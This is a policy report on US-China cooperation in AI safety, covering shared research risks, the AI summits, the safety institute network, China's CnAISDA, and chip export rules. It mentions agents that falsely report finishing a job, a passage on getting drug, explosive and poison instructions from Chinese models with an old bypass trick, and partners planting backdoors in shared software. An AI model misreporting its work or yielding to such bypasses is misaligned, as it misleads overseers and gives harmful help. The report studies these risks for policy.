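Rivals faced a shared danger in every case, including the one that failed, so a shared danger is not enough for cooperation to succeed. A host mattered when many countries took part, but the US and Soviet navies managed without one. The ability to detect cheating mattered where a government could gain by cheating in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention failed because governments could gain by cheating and inspections would have opened sensitive laboratories to outsiders.

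None of the successes required either superpower to give up a weapon it valued, so they were relatively easy to achieve. They do show that two blocs can work together without dissolving, since the West kept its restrictions on technology sales to communist countries throughout. But most of these projects needed only the two superpowers or a UN body, so they are weak evidence that the alliances helped.

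### How Bucknall and colleagues rank AI research

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, ask which technical AI safety research rivals could share without unacceptable risk to national security. Some of them have a stake in the answer. Two work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, and Yoshua Bengio is another author. They judge each area by four risks:

- Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
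- It could improve a rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It could expose secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They assess these risks in four areas. Verification research develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute its training used. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including definitions of an AI incident. Evaluations test what a model can do. Infrastructure means shared tools and computers for safety research. The ratings below are theirs, and the last column matches each area to the rungs of safety cooperation.

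| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows harm | Rung it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Incident warning, common standards |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Verified limits |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Shared test methods |
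| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Shared test methods |

**Protocols** are the strongest candidate because they mostly record what both sides already know. If the United States and China agreed on what counts as an AI incident, and on which details to report to whom, they would have specific information to send through the emergency channel they discussed in September 2026. The main risk is political. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies often bend international standards to their own advantage, but think the leading standards bodies still work well.

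Rivals could develop **verification** methods together, even though verified limits are the most demanding form of cooperation, because developing a method reveals much less than submitting to it. Scientists can work out how to prove that a training run stayed below a certain size without disclosing any real run. The Cold War offers a good precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on underground tests that the two countries had signed in 1974. Both countries ratified it in 1990.

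Checking a claim is also safer than searching for facts, because an inspector who confirms that a company trained a model on a particular dataset learns less than one who tries to find out which data the company used. Chip-based methods are riskier, because designing them could require detailed knowledge of each country's hardware, and a partner might add a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

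**Evaluations** score worse because a good test has to draw out the most a model can do. Researchers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, so a way of questioning models also made them more capable. A test for biological weapons or cyberattacks also gives a hostile developer a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased answers carry little of this risk. The ratings date from April 2025, a year before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and a cyberattack test would probably reveal more now.

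**Infrastructure** ranges from harmless to risky to share. Britain and Singapore already offer AI testing software that anyone can use. A shared computing centre would be much harder to protect from misuse, because a partner could use it to build harmful systems.

The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and they leave out benefits. Bucknall and colleagues say they do not try to identify the best areas for cooperation. It is also hard to judge from their four risks whether either government would want to cheat or would notice cheating. A shared definition of an incident does well here too, since neither side gains much by agreeing to it in bad faith. A promise to report every serious incident is more vulnerable to cheating, because a government could conceal one that embarrassed it.

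The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests another project, which Bucknall and colleagues did not assess. Both governments fear that criminals and terrorists will get powerful AI, and they could agree that neither would let its companies publish the parameters of models above a certain danger level. Everyone would notice a breach, so neither government would need to reveal its secret models. The obstacle is commercial. Chinese companies win foreign customers with open-weight models, so an American proposal to restrict such models might look like an attempt to shut those companies out.

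### What American and Chinese documents have in common

To cooperate on protocols, the two sides must also worry about similar things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. The researchers collected the documents, which include laws, technical standards and company papers, in April 2024. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

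| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, bringing companies and experts together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, unexplained decisions, failure in unusual conditions | Testing models, outside audits, licensing, labelling AI content |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability |

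On risks, American and Chinese documents overlap most on ordinary product quality, where the stakes are lowest. On catastrophic risk, they sometimes used similar wording for different purposes. CAICT, the Chinese state research body that later worked with Singapore, tested whether models gave advice on hazardous chemicals, but its framework put this under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused on how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed them. American documents also discussed the loss of human control over AI systems much more often than Chinese ones did.

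Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend different forums for different subjects. Governments would discuss tests for weapons-related abilities and ways to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Standards bodies would cover only commercial product safety. Unofficial dialogues could discuss newer ideas, such as special rules for models that use very large amounts of compute.

One proposed basis for talks is a shared fear of model theft, since both countries' documents discuss protecting parameters. But each government probably thinks the other's intelligence services are more capable of stealing models than any criminal gang, so neither will explain its defences to the other. They could avoid this problem by discussing a general standard for protecting parameters, without details of anyone's actual defences.

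The comparison is already dated, because its American side relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Since then Xi has spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, while Trump has ruled out compulsory licensing. China may now be closer to the American position of 2024 than the American government is. The grading also depended on judgment, since two of the researchers sorted each case and settled disagreements by discussion, without a statistical check on how often they agreed.

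### When safety research makes AI more capable

The strongest objection to sharing safety research is that the research can also make AI more useful, and so more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The method reduces harmful answers, but it also helped turn awkward text generators into products that millions of people use. A technique that kept AI agents under reliable control might likewise persuade an army to use agents it had not trusted before.

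The effect on the lead depends on which side gains more. In the earlier example, American companies could build a dangerous system in month 24 and Chinese companies in month 31, so the Americans could spend four months on safety work and stay three months ahead. Suppose the two sides share a safety technique that also makes training more efficient. If it saves both sides one month, the Americans still have four months for safety work. If it saves the Americans one month and the Chinese three, the dates become months 23 and 28, and the Americans have only two. Sharing would then make sense only if the technique made those two months more productive than the original four, or made the Chinese system much safer too.

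RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of weapon locks that the United States may benefit from making its competitor safer, but that it may be wiser to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on risk-management protocols or incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols but would add verification research. They have a good case where the research only helps prove what a company has done, since a method for showing how much compute a company used does not improve its next model.

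RAND's caution is more persuasive for techniques that change how a model behaves, and for tests that teach people how to get better performance from one. But formal cooperation on these may do little harm if companies already publish the work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, appeared in open papers, and developers in both countries have used it for years. RAND's caution is strongest for methods that American companies now keep secret.

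## China's place in the AI summits and the safety institute network

Governments have already tried some of this sharing in two forums. China has taken part in all four AI summits since the series began in Britain in 2023, but it has never belonged to the network of AI safety institutes that grew out of them. Comparing the two gives some idea of the drawbacks and benefits of including a rival, but the comparison is rough because the summits mostly produce declarations and the institutes mostly work on testing methods.

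### Two guest lists at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its decision to invite China divided the governing Conservative Party. Allegations that a parliamentary researcher had spied for China, which he denied, had already strained relations between the two countries, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to reconsider the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and would not keep to anything agreed at the summit, according to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, answered such criticism in an article quoted by PoliticsHome, writing that the conversation had to be global and include countries with which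 Britain had "profound differences".

Sunak invited China to only part of the summit. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, took part on the first day, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study shared risks and develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. They set no deadlines and did not commit to any testing.

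On the second day, ten countries and the EU met without China, alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes the more practical plan they agreed on. Governments would ensure that outside testers examined advanced models before and after release, work towards shared methods, and pass results to other countries where a model was in use, if they could do so safely. They would cooperate with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Asked why China was absent, Sunak said British policy was to engage with China where possible but also to protect against risks, as Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, said Britain preferred to hold some sessions with "like-minded" countries, according to Dao Insights.

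China joined one project that continued after the summit, the *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio leads. All the countries at the summit agreed to support it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). Singer and colleagues note that Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on its expert panel and that Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. It is easy for rivals to review published research together because they don't have to reveal secret tests to each other.

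### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 also had an inner and an outer group. On the first day ten countries and the EU, the same parties that had discussed testing at Bletchley, signed the Seoul Declaration. It called for promoting "democratic values", which China would have found awkward to sign. The next day 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop common thresholds for "severe" risks, such as a model that could help someone acquire biological weapons or evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

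The promise governments made in Seoul to set thresholds for catastrophic risk is the most specific they have made on the subject at any of the summits. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories wanted to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. They reached Paris without agreed thresholds, even though China was not part of the agreement.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China, France and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. By contrast, JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned in his speech against excessive regulation and said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing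 about safety". He also warned other countries about working with authoritarian governments, though neither the United States nor the United Kingdom gave China's signature as its reason for refusing to sign.

The United States signed again in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories of the declaration, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 in total. MeriTalk lists China, Russia, Iran, the United Kingdom and the EU among them. Security and trust were one of seven themes, alongside economic growth, science and wider access to AI. The signatories made only voluntary commitments, none of them concrete. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading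 the benefits of AI.

| Agreement | China | United States | Commitment on catastrophic risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Recognised the danger, promised to study it | Scientific report with Chinese experts |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | Not invited | Took part | Outside tests before and after release | Network of institutes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Promised common thresholds | No agreed thresholds by Paris |
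| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Refused | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Nothing specific | Voluntary projects |

The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the Swiss have decided against a meeting of heads of state and government to save money. This lowers the summit's status, but it might leave more room for technical work. In a consultation described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, participants from Asia asked whether the organisers would track progress on earlier commitments. If they did, the Seoul thresholds would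 be a good place to start.

### The network without China

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at Bletchley. The group that had met on the second day of that summit then agreed in Seoul to link such institutes in a network, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them later became founding members of Pax Silica. China was already outside the network a year before Pax Silica began, so Pax Silica cannot be the reason for its absence.

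The network's members have published no membership criterion that China failed to meet. Sunak and Dowden had given their reasons for the Bletchley session from which the network grew. China also had no national institute in 2024, which was a practical obstacle but probably not the deciding one. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows that the founders also admitted "government mandated offices" that worked on AI safety and evaluation, and China had state bodies that tested models. According to Singer and colleagues, American officials were also sceptical of technical cooperation because they feared it would improve Chinese systems with military uses.

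The network's joint tests have mostly examined testing methods. For the launch, American, British and Singaporean specialists led a trial of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, measuring its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up facts, and its ability in several languages. Small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. In a second round, led by Singapore, members tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and humans still had to check the AI systems that graded the answers. A third round covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

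Seemingly minor differences in testing methods could undermine a safety agreement. Suppose two governments agree that any model able to solve half the tasks in a cyberattack test needs extra safeguards. One country's institute gives the model a single attempt at each task, and it solves 40%. The other's gives it three attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, the model would fail all three only 22% of the time, so it would score 78%. In practice the score would be lower, because some tasks are too hard however often the model tries, but it could easily pass 50%. The same model would then need safeguards in one country and not in the other, although neither side had cheated.

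The network has since written guidance on this problem. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, the British member, reports that members completed their first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The document covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development,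 and stresses that trust helps people adopt the technology. The change suited the Trump administration, which had renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation six months earlier.

### China's counterpart

China launched its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris summit. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, interprets CnAISDA as a bid for a role in international discussions of AI safety after the network had left China out. The most detailed account, by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, traces the idea to the months after the Bletchley summit. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly to Max Tegmark's comments about a Chinese institute. Several groups then seem to have competed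 to become that institute.

CnAISDA brings together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose among them. As of mid-2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. Its main purpose was to represent China abroad, and it also advised the government. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, which suits both foreign and domestic audiences.

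The association's influence comes more from its members than from its resources. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, have warned publicly about catastrophic risk. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, promoted the association's launch. At the Paris event, the association proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might cause a catastrophe, and a global ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. Fu also defended China's open-weight models. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find.

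CnAISDA has stayed active internationally since then. In July 2026 it held a closed workshop in Shanghai with more than 70 participants, including visitors from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing of advanced models, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Other speakers covered safety benchmarks and a scale for rating the maturity of a developer's safety work. The Tsinghua institute does not mention any joint test with a foreign institute in its account, and the network still had the same ten members that month as at its founding.

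### Whether China's presence weakened the texts

China's presence cannot explain why the wording on extreme risk in the summit declarations weakened. China signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but the wording was strongest at Bletchley and weaker at the later two.

Changes in the summits' hosts and in the American government may explain the move away from safety. Ministers in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety while Joe Biden was still president. France and India widened the agenda further, and more governments took part, many of them more worried about access to AI than about losing control of it. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vance's speech there showed how far American priorities had moved. The safety institute network also moved away from the word "safety" and had no Chinese member, so Chinese membership cannot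 explain the change there.

The two days at Bletchley are better evidence for critics of including China. The host and the week were the same, but only the group without China agreed on practical testing. China's absence cannot be the only reason, because India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were also missing on the second day, and a group of 11 with the main AI companies in the room would find it easier to agree on testing than a group of 29. Still, it is hard to imagine American companies discussing access to their unreleased models in front of a Chinese vice-minister.

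At the Seoul summit, ministers kept the thresholds in the text and accepted that China would not sign. A summit run this way can include a rival without giving it a veto, but the resulting agreement covers only one side of the AI race.

### What each side gains and loses

The argument for excluding China is that the network's members need to keep secrets and speak candidly. So far their joint tests have involved little that needs protecting, since anyone could download the models used in the first two rounds. Testing unreleased models for weapons-related abilities is more sensitive, but this happens mainly between individual companies and the American or British institute, so admitting China to the network would not automatically give it access to those tests. The Canadian institute has also suggested a rule that could apply to any partner, under which evaluators would explain their aims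 and methods openly but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards.

Specialists may describe their failures more freely among allies, but this is harder to judge because frank conversations leave no public record. Concern about candour will also grow as the network does more testing of AI agents for cyberattack skills.

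CnAISDA can supply little of the information that inclusion is supposed to bring, because it does not test models itself, and Singer and colleagues found that the quality of its members' tests was sometimes unclear. Foreign institutes can already download and examine China's open-weight models without permission. If China had a seat, the other members would mostly learn what Chinese testers look for, and they would have people to call when a test of a Chinese model produced an alarming result.

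The evidence for a shared vocabulary is better. In Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger protective action. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed, and two more joined around the Paris summit. An industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry then wrote its own version of the commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that ideas can cross a political divide without a treaty. It supports including China, although some Chinese scientists were already worried about the dangers of AI in the late 2010s.

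China's adoption of international safety vocabulary does not mean its models are safer. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, wrote in late 2025 that his group had obtained instructions for making drugs, explosives and poisons from DeepSeek and Alibaba models, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. He also quotes an official commentary in which one stated aim of a Chinese safety framework is to "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. Colville still thinks China has to take part in global cooperation, but not lead it. His tests are small, and models from every country have such weaknesses, but the results are a good reason to judge Chinese participants by how their models perform in tests rather than by the language they adopt.

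China's exclusion may have had one unplanned benefit. Foreign institutes gave Chinese scientists an example to cite at home and a group to try to join, much as trade pressure and the desire for standing drew China towards the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But that group told applicants what they had to do. In the Bletchley testing agreement, participants said only that they would look to work with further countries "as appropriate". Without published conditions, CnAISDA's leaders have little to show their government in return for doing more.

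### Letting China part of the way in

The simplest form of partial inclusion is observer status. The network's meeting in Seoul already included companies and civil society groups, and its guidance is public. Chinese specialists could attend sessions on published methods and leave before members discussed anything sensitive, as Wu did at Bletchley. This would reveal almost nothing but would probably achieve little.

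Joint tests on harmless tasks would be more useful. Each side could test one American and one Chinese open-weight model in English and Mandarin, measuring how often an AI agent leaks private information or falsely reports that it has finished a job. They would compare scores and trace each disagreement to its cause, such as the number of attempts allowed. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on a similar exercise, in which testers try to make a system fail. BAAI is on an American trade blacklist, so CAICT or Tsinghua might be an easier partner for the network.

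The network would learn little about catastrophic risk directly from these tests, because getting a model to reveal a private address takes different skills from finding out whether it can design a pathogen. Chinese companies might also advertise their participation as proof that their products were safe. The network could reduce that danger by publishing all the results, including poor ones, and by making each further step depend on how the last one went. If the Chinese testers reported their methods fully and others could reproduce their scores, the next round could cover safeguards against cyberattacks, using tasks that are already public.

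The members would have to agree first, and the American institute is the most likely to object. Singer and colleagues described little interest in Washington in working with CnAISDA, and proposed laws to restrict joint AI research with China could make cooperation even harder. Britain, as coordinator, could propose a limited test for the Geneva summit and let members choose whether to take part. If the United States stayed out, the others would gain experience working with Chinese testers, but none of them has the American institute's access to the companies that build most of the leading models.

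## Whether chip limits and demands to choose a side push states toward Chinese AI

Most countries will use AI built elsewhere, so the safety of their systems depends partly on which suppliers they choose. Critics of American policy argue that it pushes these countries towards China by limiting their access to chips and pressing them to choose a side. They are right only if the policy makes governments look for other suppliers and China can provide what those governments want. China can supply some layers of the AI stack much more easily than others, so the effect may differ for chips, cloud services, models and standards.

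### The Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. In the preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces, officials cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also said these models could bring large benefits in the hands of vetted users.

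The more immediate worry was that Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded when the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies.

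The rule sorted countries into three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists them in full. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect BIS to refuse a licence. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a limit on how many chips it could receive. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates as examples. The rule also split the EU, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle.

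BIS measured the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI at the time, has a TPP of about 16,000. The table shows what the rule would have allowed in Malaysia, a middle-tier country.

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences for the whole country, 2025–27 | 790 million TPP | 49,000 |
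| The same, if the government gave Washington assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 99,000 |
| One company with national approval, by 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 317,000 |
| One small buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| An American cloud company with universal approval | 7% of all its AI chips | 70,000, if it owned 1 million |

The basic limit of 49,000 H100s was small next to Malaysia's plans. With cooling and networking, that many chips draw about 70 megawatts, or some 2% of the three gigawatts that Patel described, although much of that capacity would never have held AI chips. But BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips belonging to approved companies did not count toward the national total. An approved American cloud company could therefore have installed more chips in Malaysia than all the country's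 unapproved companies combined.

A Malaysian company could also have applied for approval. Its government would first have needed an arrangement with Washington, and the company would have had to show that it no longer depended on China for advanced AI chips or certain networking equipment. Under the framework, companies seeking approval thus had to choose a side 18 months before the State Department drafted a letter asking governments to do so.

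The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but its threshold rose with the best openly published model, so a strong open-weight release from China would have freed more American models from control.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the framework. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Several of Pax Silica's early members, including India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had been in the middle tier, so their status was a serious problem for a government that wanted to recruit them.

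BIS never enforced the limits, so no country can have turned to Chinese suppliers because the limits left it short of chips. At most, governments learned from the limits how an American administration might treat them later.

### Selling the whole stack

The Trump administration's alternative was to promote American AI abroad. In July 2025 the president ordered a programme to spread American technologies, "standards, and governance models" (The White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*). The order, also published in the Federal Register (2025), makes it American policy to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department launched the programme that October to promote "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*).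 CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reports that the department then began assembling a menu of these packages to offer allies and partners.

Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, argues that American trade threats and attacks on other countries' digital rules had made even close allies reconsider buying all their AI from the United States. But the allies he describes were not turning to China. The EU was putting billions of euros into its own AI industry, and Japan and Australia planned to support domestic companies. A government that distrusts Washington can therefore try to build its own AI, although it will probably need Nvidia chips.

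The Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave these governments another reason for caution. A ministry that rents access to an American model could lose it overnight, but one that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. This favours Chinese suppliers mainly because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The effect on adoption is hard to measure because every customer lost access, leaving no unaffected countries for comparison.

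### The draft letter

Two months later Reuters saw the State Department's draft letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement on AI opportunity, though The Straits Times reported that the department meant it for only about a dozen. The department wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". According to Reuters, Washington hoped to deny China resources for the AI race. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether officials might change it first.

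The penalty was exclusion from Pax Silica. Members can take part in shared investment projects, but the June statement offers its other signatories only a symbolic common purpose. In Nordhaus's clubs, staying out has to be worse than joining, and by that standard the threat is weak. A government would worry more that tariffs or slower chip licences might follow, but the draft as reported mentions neither. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would stifle progress in AI and serve nobody's interests.

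Siding with the United States does not guarantee access to its chips. In November 2026 Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, and within a day the US Commerce Department put Singapore on a list of countries that need licences for advanced American chips.

### Licences for data centres abroad

The November rule targets the remote renting that Patel described. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The supplier can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. A data centre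 that later takes on a large Chinese customer also needs permission, even for chips it has already installed.

About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a higher risk of buyers passing chips on to China. US-based companies are exempt in these five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for preapproved companies. It adds that chip designers based in Israel, another founder of Pax Silica, cannot qualify for one of the two approvals that exempt a designer's chips from a new licence requirement.

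The rule formally repealed the Diffusion Framework, including its national limits. A Malaysian company no longer has to compete with its neighbours for a fixed quota, but it needs a licence that an American company building next door does not. Governments that disliked their second-tier status in 2025 could reasonably see this as a milder form of the same treatment.

### Chips and cloud services in Malaysia

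Malaysia had good reason to turn to Chinese chips. The Diffusion Framework would have limited its purchases of US chips, and Chinese companies were already among its best data-centre customers. Malaysia has also joined WAICO but not Pax Silica.

In guidance published alongside the repeal, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, 2025). Six days later, on 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI equipment by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

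Malaysia then moved closer to the American position. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that also covered critical minerals, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Shortly before the November rule, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. American pressure led Malaysia to police its data centres more closely, but Chinese companies remained customers.

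Huawei also had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Even if Huawei had exported every chip and each had matched an H100, they would have filled the Diffusion Framework's basic limit for only four countries. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered chips in the low thousands to buyers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand but had not yet closed a deal.

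This evidence is more than a year old, and Huawei planned to make far more chips in 2026. Critics of the limits can also argue that, in the long term, any customer Nvidia may not serve freely could turn to Huawei once it has chips to spare. Huawei sold telephone networks across Africa and Asia despite years of American warnings. But Chinese demand will probably absorb the extra output for some time, because Beijing has been steering its companies away from Nvidia and Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia does. Until that changes, a government that cannot get enough American chips is more likely to go without than to buy Chinese ones.

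Malaysia's data centres depend on Chinese companies as cloud customers. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, described a Malaysian company, YTL Power, that was building a data centre with Nvidia across the border from Singapore while the Chinese operator GDS worked with YTL next door. Under the November rule, a data centre like this may have to choose between large Chinese customers and American chips. If it kept the Chinese customers, they would want to install Chinese hardware as soon as they could get enough of it. Limits on renting chips could therefore bring Huawei's chips to Southeast Asia even if no government there chose them, but only when Huawei has a surplus.

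### Why Chinese models spread

Chinese companies have had much more success abroad with models. A model costs almost nothing to copy, and developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publish the parameters of many of their models. According to a 2025 study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16% for American developers.

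The most widely quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. Its *State of AI* (2025), a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, measured usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year.

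These figures are weak evidence about which countries are switching to Chinese AI. Most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini don't use OpenRouter, and neither do companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines. Counting tokens also gives heavy users more weight. A programmer whose coding agent processes 50 million tokens a day counts as much as 5,000 teachers who use 10,000 each, so a few popular coding tools can change the shares within weeks.

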